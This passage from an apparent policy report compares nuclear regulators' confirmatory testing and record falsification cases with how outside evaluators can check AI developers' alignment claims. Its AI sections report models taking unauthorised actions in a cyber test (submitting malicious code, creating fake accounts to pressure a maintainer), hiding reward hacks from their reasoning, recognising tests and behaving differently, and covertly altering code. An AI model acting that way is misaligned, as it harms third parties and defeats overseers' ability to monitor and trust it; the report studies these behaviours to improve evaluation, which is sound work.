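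### Cautious rules, then a larger test

The AEC issued its final rules on 28 December 1973. They survive, with amendments, as section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations and Appendix K to Part 50. Section 50.46 limits the temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) during a loss-of-coolant accident. Appendix K lists assumptions that companies must use to calculate that temperature. One is the extra 20% of heat that NuScale had to include. Another is that emergency water is lost if it enters while steam is still rushing out of a broken inlet pipe, as happened in Semiscale.

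Most reactor manufacturers had asked for weaker rules. Henry Kendall, the physicist who led the challengers' technical work, called the changes largely "cosmetic" because the experimental data were still missing. The two sides disagreed about the size of the safety margin, which nobody had measured.

The NRC took over regulation from the AEC in 1975. *Need for NRC-Sponsored Confirmatory Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Design*, an NRC staff paper (Taylor, 1992), explains that the agency had used cautious assumptions to make up for missing data when it licensed plants, but still needed experiments to measure how cautious they were. The most ambitious experiments used the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT) in Idaho, which had a real nuclear core. The AEC had planned LOFT since the early 1960s but diverted some of the project's money to other reactors, and the first test with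 nuclear fuel did not take place until December 1978.

The results were reassuring. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, by Leach and Linebarger, describes how water briefly wetted the fuel rods again early in the first two large-break tests with nuclear fuel, limiting their temperature. Under Appendix K, companies may not count on that early cooling, so the computer programs predicted higher temperatures than the researchers measured. In a harsher test in June 1982, researchers switched off the main pumps within a second of the break and delayed the emergency water. The cladding temperature peaked at about 805°C, roughly 400 degrees below the limit, and the water then covered the core again. The researchers found no evidence of core damage.

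Companies also benefited from this research. In 1988 the NRC began letting them replace the assumptions in Appendix K with realistic calculations, as long as they accounted for the uncertainty.

But the tests came too late to inform the decision that had caused the dispute. Dozens of large reactors were already running by 1978, so a bad result would have forced the NRC to choose between shutting them down and accepting a known danger. The early research had also concentrated on large breaks. In March 1979, a small leak led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water. NRC staff then found they had too little data on small leaks in reactors of that make. By Taylor's count, LOFT eventually ran seven small-break tests and four large-break ones.

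### Why the NRC wanted its own data on the AP600

In June 1992, Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP600, a 600-megawatt reactor that relies on gravity instead of pumps to supply emergency water. Gravity can do this only after valves have released most of the pressure in the reactor. Rhee, Kukita and Schultz (1995) explain in *NRC Confirmatory AP600 Safety System Phase I Testing* that the forces involved are small, so a slight change in pressure somewhere in the pipes could delay the water.

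Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* relies on tests done for the AP600, an earlier and smaller reactor design. It reports that Westinghouse tested many parts separately, including full-size pressure-release equipment. Westinghouse also planned to test a scale model of the whole cooling system at Oregon State University, but only at low pressure. Westinghouse argued that computer programs checked against tests of individual parts could cover the earlier, high-pressure stage of an accident.

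NRC staff disagreed. They identified three types of accident in which the safety systems would start while the pressure was still high, and worried that the systems could interfere with one another. They told Westinghouse either to test the whole system at high pressure or to change the design so that it relied less on untested behaviour, for instance by adding a pumped safety system. Westinghouse chose to test, using a facility in Italy called SPES-2.

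The staff also wanted their own data, mainly to check the computer program they used to audit Westinghouse's calculations. Taylor reports that almost every test on whole cooling systems in the previous 20 years had exposed a weakness in such programs. By running its own tests, the NRC could also investigate problems that Westinghouse had not considered or that emerged during the review.

The NRC considered sharing Westinghouse's facility at Oregon State, but staff doubted that they could justify waiving the conflict-of-interest rules, and Westinghouse would need it first. The NRC initially decided to build its own low-pressure model for about $2 million. In the end, it used the Oregon State facility, with small changes to the valves and instruments. For high-pressure tests, it paid to modify ROSA, a much larger facility in Japan.

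| Facility | Who ran the AP600 tests | Volume compared with the AP600 | Height and pressure | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPES-2, Italy | Westinghouse | 1/395 | Full height, full pressure | 11 |
| Oregon State University | Westinghouse and the NRC | 1/200 | Quarter height, low pressure | 25 by Westinghouse, 46 by the NRC |
| ROSA, Japan | NRC and Japan's atomic research institute | 1/30 | Full height, full pressure | 14 in the first phase |

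### What the second set of tests found

The core stayed cool in all 14 of the first ROSA tests, but Rhee and colleagues identified three effects that needed a closer look: suddenly condensing steam could send a shock through the pipes, cold water returning to one pipe created a large temperature difference inside it, and flows throughout the system began to oscillate late in the accident. Shotkin and Kukita (1997) later reviewed the data and identified events that suggested ways the release of pressure or the flow of water could be delayed. The results supported Westinghouse's main conclusion and gave the NRC a list of effects to examine before it approved the design.

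The NRC labelled only three of its 46 Oregon State tests as counterparts of Westinghouse tests at the same facility. Many of the others were harsher, with several valves stuck or a backup system missing. Repeating a few tests checked that the results were reproducible, while the harsher tests showed how much could go wrong before the core lost its cooling.

This second approach was more revealing for the AP1000, which has a more powerful core. Westinghouse wanted to rely on its AP600 tests, but NRC staff concluded that it had not shown those tests covered the conditions needed to check how its computer programs modeled water carried out of the reactor by steam. Oregon State modified its facility in 2002, and the US Department of Energy and the NRC each sponsored new tests.

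In *Confirmatory Testing Investigating Advanced Passive Plant Thermal-Hydraulics*, Welter, Bajorek and colleagues (2005) report tests in which two of the four final pressure-release valves failed. The core stayed covered when both failed valves were on the same side as the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure. In two tests with both failures on the other side, emergency water did not arrive in time and the core overheated until its electric heaters switched off automatically. Welter and colleagues stress that such double failures are very unlikely, and that the core stays covered in the accidents the design must withstand. Still, a regulator that had repeated tests of only those accidents would not have learned how much the location of the failed valves mattered.

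### When the records were false

The Semiscale and AP600 tests addressed honest uncertainty. Two other cases concerned companies whose records were unreliable.

In August 2002, Japan's nuclear safety agency announced that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) appeared to have falsified inspection records in 29 cases since the late 1980s. Many involved cracks in the steel cylinder around a reactor's core. The agency learned of this from a whistleblower, Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for the American company General Electric and wrote to the Japanese government in 2000. Officials took two years to reach a conclusion, and during that time they revealed his identity to TEPCO.

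TEPCO also cheated on leak tests at one Fukushima reactor in 1991 and 1992, when workers pumped air into the containment to hide the true leak rate. Those tests were part of the government's periodic inspections, so official oversight did not guarantee an honest reading. By April 2003, TEPCO had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

A second inspection of the steel would probably have revealed the cracks much earlier. But the reactors were familiar designs that had run for years, and the records looked normal, so the authorities had little reason to order one.

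Areva, a French reactor manufacturer, owned the Creusot Forge, which made heavy steel parts. In 2014, Areva tested a reactor lid similar to the one for a new plant at Flamanville and found too much carbon in part of the steel, which made it less tough than expected. The French regulator asked for a review of the forge's work, then for a longer one because the first did not go back far enough. In April 2016, Areva reported irregularities in the files of about 400 parts made since 1965, including manufacturing details and test results that were inconsistent, altered or missing. About 50 of the parts were thought to be in French reactors. One reactor, at Fessenheim, stayed shut until 2018 while its owner and the regulator investigated a suspect part.

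The problems at Creusot therefore went undetected for up to 50 years. A test of a similar part gave the first warning, and an inspection of old files revealed the extent of the problems. Repeating a calculation based on the false records would have exposed neither case. It helped to measure the actual steel, to have access to the original files and to have a person willing to report what he had seen.

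### When a regulator should run its own tests

No regulator can repeat every test, but these cases suggest that repetition is most valuable when a design is new, lacks an operating history, or could fail with severe consequences. The AP600 used familiar physics in a new arrangement, and NRC staff mainly feared that its parts would interact in ways nobody had predicted. The FAA relies on years of service to reveal faults in engines, but a regulator cannot do this for a reactor that has no operating history, and it cannot wait for a meltdown to reveal them.

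The clearest warning sign is a model used outside the range of its tests. The AEC did this when it relied on programs that had never predicted a realistic loss of coolant, and Westinghouse proposed to do it for the AP600 at high pressure and again for the AP1000. Reviewers can find this problem on paper by comparing test conditions with accident conditions, but only new tests, a more cautious rule or a different design can fix it. Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction times had the same weakness.

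None of these reasons would have led a regulator to TEPCO's cracked steel. To find false records, a regulator also needs to re-inspect some ordinary equipment at random and protect people who report wrongdoing.

The main argument against repetition is that it is slow and expensive. In January 1992, NRC staff set aside $5 million to modify and use a foreign facility. By May 1994, the estimate for the first phase at ROSA was $10.5 million (Taylor, 1994, *Confirmatory High Pressure Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Safety Systems*). The yen had risen, Japan had charged a consumption tax and Westinghouse had changed its design during the work. The first test took place about six months late, and a second phase would cost up to $3.5 million more. Building a new American facility would have cost an estimated $25 million to $30 million.

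The NRC's outside advisers wrote in 1991 that they were not convinced a high-pressure facility was necessary. Westinghouse also worried about giving its design to a Japanese institute that was developing a competing reactor, although a non-disclosure agreement dealt with that. The tests were not legally required for approval, and they mostly confirmed what Westinghouse had said.

The tests may still have been worth the NRC's money. Suppose there was a 2% chance that they would reveal a fault that would cost $1 billion to fix after construction. Avoiding that risk would be worth $20 million, more than the $14 million estimated for both phases. These odds and repair costs are invented, and they leave out the value of preventing an accident. Cost is a much stronger reason not to repeat tests of a minor change to a proven design, where a serious fault is less likely.

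Delay was also less of a problem than it first appeared. The NRC's technical review of the AP600 lasted until September 1998 (Travers, 1999, *Proposed Rule*), so the first ROSA results arrived years before the decision. Staff had been willing to finish their tests after approval because the tests were only meant to confirm a safety margin. LOFT shows the risk of that approach, because a regulator may find it hard to act on bad results once companies have built the plants.

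### Relying on tests by other agencies

Recent American reforms are intended to reduce repetition. President Trump's May 2025 order told the NRC to create a faster route for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested and shown to work safely. The NRC is to consider only the new risks of using these designs commercially, without revisiting risks the other department has already addressed. The order also told the NRC's outside advisers to concentrate on truly novel or noteworthy issues.

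A companion order set up a Department of Energy programme for test reactors outside the department's national laboratories, with a goal of starting at least three by 4 July 2026. A working reactor can provide better evidence than a scale model because it has real fuel and no distortions of scale. But months of normal operation provide little evidence about emergency cooling unless someone deliberately tests it, and a company may change the design before selling it.

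Tests by another agency are also less independent than they sound. Companies in the Department of Energy's programme build and operate their own reactors, so the department mostly supervises their tests instead of repeating them. The department is also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Congress separated promotion from regulation when it abolished the AEC, partly because of the dispute over emergency cooling. If the NRC accepts the department's conclusions without checking the data behind them, regulation will again depend on an agency that wants the reactors to succeed.

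## Applying the aviation and nuclear conditions to claims about AI alignment

Aviation and nuclear regulators rely on companies' own tests under six main conditions. The table applies each one to an alignment claim. The third column lists what developers or governments could supply now if they chose to, and the last column lists what nobody yet knows how to supply.

| Condition | Example | What developers or governments could do now | What science cannot yet supply |
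|---|---|---|---|
| A standard fixed beforehand | An airliner must meet the rules in force when the company applies | Publish pass marks and keep to them | A good measure of alignment |
| A tested article that matches the product | Conformity checks before flight tests | Check that the model and safeguards in use are the ones staff tested | Proof that the tests cover the ways people will use the model |
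| Witnessed or traceable tests | Nuclear test records identify who took each reading | Keep every transcript and let outsiders sample them | A fully reliable way to judge millions of transcripts |
| Full disclosure to the decider | The NRC's docket holds whatever its staff rely on | Give a regulator the unredacted evidence | Knowledge of dangers the developer has not found |
| Repetition for novel hazards | The NRC paid for its own AP600 tests | Give outsiders the model to test | A test that a misaligned model could not recognise and pass |
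| Penalties for false statements | A manufacturer can lose its certificate | Punish false statements about tests | A way to prove that a claim of alignment is false |

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a useful case for these conditions because it sets out its argument step by step.

### Anthropic's argument, claim by claim

Anthropic considers the danger that a model will use powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. The company lists eight ways this could happen. A model could deliberately do poor work on safety research in general, or undermine particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or training data to help a later misaligned model. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could interfere with other AI developers or with major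 governments.

Anthropic then divides naturally arising misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, which means it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means it appears in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the risk is the product of three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm expected if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

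Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so it helps only if someone can estimate the factors. Anthropic estimates them in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", and supports those estimates with eight claims.

| Claim | Anthropic's main grounds | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose | Tests in which models were poor at hiding their reasoning and actions | Similar tests on released models, but not on Model 2 |
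| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Past misbehaviour seems to come from trying too hard to finish a task | Published incidents, but not the rest of the records |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments, the training process and alignment tests | Some of the tests, but little about training |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The same grounds, held with less confidence, and the difficulty of carrying out a harmful plan | The same as for Claim 3 |
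| 5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | A model would need several attempts, and monitoring would probably catch one | The reasoning, but not how well the monitoring works |
| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Largely the same monitoring | The same as for Claim 5 |
| 7. The eight pathways cover enough of the danger | Reasoning about what could go wrong | Most of the reasoning |
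| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Planting it undetected would be hard, and few people would want to | The reasoning, but not the company's security |

Every claim except Claim 7 therefore rests substantially on private evidence. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 because of its reasoning, arguing that a company's plans for eight listed dangers are little evidence of how it would cope with a danger it has not listed.

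Claim 1 matters most. Anthropic often treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that a model is not misaligned, which works only if models cannot hide their misbehaviour. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in 1,000. If each fails if and only if Claim 1 is false, all three will fail one time in ten.

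Claim 5 also depends on monitors having an independent chance of catching each harmful attempt. If that chance were 30%, they would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But if they could not recognise a particular kind of misbehaviour, they would miss all ten. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice, since the company took months to notice that its cyber tests had a live internet connection.

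Claim 3 relies partly on experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave. The misbehaviour was easy to see, and the company thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as severe. Anthropic became less confident of this after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one of the most serious known cases of misalignment, Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its evidence for Claim 2, on the harm from known misalignment, was therefore incomplete.

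Together, the claims implied that the risk was "very low", but Anthropic raised its rating to "low" to allow for greater uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed with the final rating despite doubting several of the claims. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR also agreed with it on balance, mainly because they thought the models' abilities were limited.

Anthropic itself lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which would undermine Claim 1. Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models poor evidence for Claim 3. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, which would weaken its alignment tests. Some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects, which would weaken Claim 4. Mowshowitz complains that the report concedes points like these without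 changing its conclusions.

### Conditions that developers and governments could meet now

An AI developer can match its product to the version it tested more exactly than an aircraft manufacturer can. A model is a file of numbers, so the developer can compute a short digital fingerprint that changes if any number does, and an evaluator can use it to check that the model in use is the one the developer tested. The developer also needs to check the safeguards around the model. A regular check of what contractors were using would have revealed, long before eleven months had passed, that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off.

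Matching test conditions to real use is harder for an AI model than for an airliner. An airliner flies within stated limits on weight and speed, and the manufacturer can test near those limits. People give a model new instructions, tools and documents every day, and nobody knows which differences between a test and real use will affect its behaviour.

Traceable records are also feasible, since Anthropic already keeps hundreds of millions of transcripts. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The NRC's quality assurance rules are meant to catch such errors.

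Judging so many records is a scientific problem as well as an administrative one. Anthropic relied on Claude to review the transcripts that its search for break-ins had flagged. A reviewing model may share blind spots with the model it reviews, just as two airspeed sensors from the same faulty batch can both show the same wrong speed.

Developers can show trusted readers material that they don't publish. For a pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about it. METR later reviewed parts of that report. But METR could only comment, and Anthropic decided its own rating, whereas the FAA or the NRC can refuse an applicant approval.

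Even full disclosure would cover only what the company knows. Boeing had a record of the test pilot's ten-second reaction and could have handed it over. If a model has a form of misalignment that nobody has detected, Anthropic cannot disclose it.

Outsiders have sometimes had enough access to run their own tests. AISI tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. But Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. A regulator with the FAA's powers could have required the test.

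Governments can also punish false statements about a test, such as an invented number of runs or the wrong model version. The rating itself is harder to police because Anthropic's definition of misalignment assumes a full understanding of what the model is doing, which may require tools that do not yet exist. A prosecutor might show that a company did not believe its own rating of "low", but would struggle to show that the rating was false.

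### The missing standard

Anthropic could do more to set its standard in advance. Its February report organised the argument about this danger around sabotage and drew first on prior expectations and an alignment assessment. By August, the company had replaced that structure with the eight claims. The new argument may be better, but readers cannot tell how much of the change from "very low" to "low" came from the models and how much from the new method.

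Between the two reports, Anthropic also rewrote its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the new research threshold acceptable, but worries that the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. More generally, he expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. An aircraft manufacturer cannot rewrite an FAA rule, though it can ask the agency for an exemption.

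Even a developer that never changed its rules would need something to measure. The FAA can set a limit on engine shutdowns because engineers agree on what a shutdown is and can count them. Nobody can count misaligned computations, and by Anthropic's definition some of them may never be observable. In a post on automating alignment research, Anthropic calls it "enormously challenging" to measure whether such research succeeds. Researchers instead use benchmarks for visible failures such as deception and flattery.

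Developers can train models to score higher on those benchmarks. In the work described in the same post, Claude, without human direction, trained other models to improve on several public ones. A regulator that set a pass mark on one of these benchmarks would need to know whether a higher score meant a better-aligned model.

### Training that improves the score

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. It uses tests in which a model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger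 set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

Next, they trained the model on conversations much less like the tests, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This improved test scores by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Someone who repeated only the original tests could not have told which model was better aligned.

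Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training a model on cases like the test could suppress misbehaviour on the test without reducing it on separate audits. They called this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect. They write that Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 did in situations unlike those Sonnet 4.5 was trained on.

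The same experiments also show that some alignment training carries over to new situations, so a better score sometimes reflects better behaviour beyond the test. According to Anthropic's shorter post of the same name, *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test, where Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Most of those models never trained on similar cases. But a test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish them. When Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tried new scenarios, they found leading models covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud and mislabelling transcripts to influence later results.

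Training can also remove the evidence that testers look for. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the grading put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Language about reward hacking (taking a shortcut to a good grade without properly doing the task) became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

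If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by how often it discussed shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, and the size of the effect may differ in a large model.

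The finding is still relevant to Anthropic's Claim 1, which relies partly on models being poor at keeping things out of their written reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed that reasoning to grading pressure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

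### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could detect an official emissions test from clues such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the full emissions controls only when these clues matched a laboratory test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. A regulator could have repeated the laboratory test on thousands of cars and recorded a pass each time. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road with portable equipment, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

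Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who had ordered it. An AI model may learn to recognise tests as it becomes more capable, without anyone intending it. Its developer may not know whether this ability changes the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and notes that the model does not always put this awareness into words. The company now also looks for it inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the results. An investigator with tools that read a model's internal state examines each audit transcript, and a judging model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the audited model treated the situation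 as a test and that this affected a real choice. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Suppose a developer reports 300 runs without a failure, and the model treated 43% of them as tests. If only the other 171 runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.8%. The correction would be larger if the model were best at recognising the tests that matter most. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether any such correction is right.

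Under Claim 3, Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz replies that awareness undermines them more when the model is dangerous. A safe model passes whether or not it recognises the test, so awareness mainly raises the pass rate of unsafe models, which makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is safe.

Testers can try to make tests more realistic. AISI adapted Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured whether four models would sabotage safety research in such settings, and separately whether the models could distinguish a test from real use. Readers learn much more from both results than from a sabotage rate alone.

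A road test was a fairly safe way to catch Volkswagen, but an equivalent test of an AI model may require giving it access to the real world, where it can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The code was rejected, and investigators found no real-world harm.

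In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

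eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an Anthropic assessment in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for the earlier model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or greater awareness of being tested.

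If Mythos 5.1 took no harmful actions whenever it recognised a test, and otherwise behaved exactly as its predecessor did, it would need to recognise about 62% of the runs as tests to account for the whole fall in harmful actions from 80% to 30%. If it recognised only 35%, its rate in Anthropic's separate audits, harmful actions would fall only to 52%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the improvement. Evaluators cannot apply the audit rate directly to a different test, so they would need to measure test awareness in the same runs. Repeating the simulation without that measurement would only confirm the 30% rate, without showing how much of the improvement came from test awareness.

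### The advantage of being able to copy a model

AI models are much easier to test repeatedly than aircraft or reactors. A developer can copy a model exactly and run thousands of copies at once, while the NRC spent millions of dollars on 14 tests at ROSA. Running many copies can reveal failures too rare to appear in a 300-hour flight-test programme. Evaluators can also restart a model from the moment before it misbehaved, change one detail and see whether it misbehaves again, which accident investigators cannot do with a flight crew.

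Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a thousand copies of a model that recognises a test will probably all behave well in it. To detect such a model, evaluators need to change the test or examine the model's internals, as Anthropic does when it measures evaluation awareness.

Outsiders can repeat some training experiments too, using models that anyone can download. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly. The open models consistently learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment appeared only in some tests and at inconsistent rates. The difference could come from the models, the training or a detail that Anthropic never published. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the original finding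 applies to every model.

Developers can also deliberately build misaligned models and test whether evaluators catch them, whereas no aviation regulator would try this with a defective airliner. These tests could estimate how often unsafe models pass, a figure missing from most safety reports. If evaluators caught 19 out of 20 such models, the pass rate would be about 5%. If safe models passed the same test 95% of the time, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 19, compared with 4.75 in the earlier worked example. But the 5% rate would apply only to misalignment like the kind the researchers had built in. The models that Anthropic trained to misbehave did so openly, so catching them is weak evidence that its tests would catch subtle misalignment.

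## Choosing what an outside evaluator must be able to see and run

How much an outside evaluator needs to see depends on what the developer has claimed. Anyone with an account can check whether a public chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas. To check whether an unreleased model has tampered with its developer's monitoring, an evaluator needs the model, the monitoring software and records of how staff used both. Someone deciding whether to rely on an outside evaluation can ask what evidence would show the claim to be false, and whether the evaluator could have seen it.

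An evaluator can also be right about what it examined and still mislead readers about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an evaluator may find the main public product well controlled while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the evaluation. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still help with them when other software breaks the work into many small steps. Good security around the public product gives little protection if thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded internal server.

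### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, or some of its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). With white-box access, the evaluator has the full model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and can retrain it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also includes training data and development documents in white-box access.

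Authors draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows black-box access to include a model's full written reasoning, because the model produces it as text. But customers rarely get that text, so in practice access to it is closer to grey-box. An evaluator's list of what it could see and run is more informative than any of these labels.

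Public testing needs only black-box access. Gray Swan runs new models through its own safety tests, 17 of them by early December 2026, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. These results help a customer compare the two models better than either developer's system card could, because the same outsider gave both models the same tasks.

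The tracker's results on safeguards are easier to misread. Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan also keeps its questions private to prevent developers from training on them, so readers cannot repeat its tests either and have to trust Gray Swan instead of the developer.

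Outsiders cannot run black-box tests on a model that the company never releases. Such tests are also a poor way to learn why a model behaved well, since a refusal may come from a separate filter rather than the model, or the model may have recognised the test.

Evaluators can answer some of these questions with grey-box access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided its most capable internal models, their full reasoning text, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. Evaluators can also ask for a version without safeguards. If that version can complete a dangerous task, the developer's claim depends entirely on the safeguards; otherwise, it does not depend on them.

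OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a good example of what evaluators can learn from a model's reasoning text. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its scores showed little sign of deliberate underperformance. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of Apollo's comparison samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

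Reasoning text reveals only what the model writes down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's examination of the internals of Mythos Preview, which found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%. The model mentioned such awareness at a rate of only 0.8%, so an evaluator who read only its reasoning would have greatly underestimated how often it occurred.

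White-box access can also include training records, which show what the developer rewarded. If a model learned to hide its shortcuts because graders penalised it for mentioning them, as in Google's small training run, the records might reveal the reason for a reassuring score, which tests of the finished model could not. But an evaluator who has every number in a model may still not understand it, and may find no sign of a hidden aim because they lack a tool that would recognise one.

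### Access levels for the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It refers to three standards without saying what access each requires. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each standard.

The first level is black-box access with minimal information about the model, which they match to "best practice". They think it might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. For a model with a significant jump in ability, they propose a second level of grey-box access and substantial information, which they match to "the state of the art". The third level adds white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as a step change in ability or a release decision that depends on the results. They match this level to the code's phrase "more innovative".

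Their proposal also treats time as a form of access. Evaluators need time to build tests, fix mistakes and rerun any that give strange results. In practice, they have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short period of white-box access may produce less evidence than a month of grey-box access.

These levels, which Charnock and colleagues designed for tests of dangerous abilities, fit alignment claims less well. A minor update may leave a model's skill at chemistry almost unchanged, so a black-box check could be enough. But a small change in how the developer grades the model during training could alter how readily the model hides things, and black-box tests might show only that its behaviour had improved. For an alignment claim, a regulator should ask what changed in training as well as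 how much more the model can do.

### The case for deeper access

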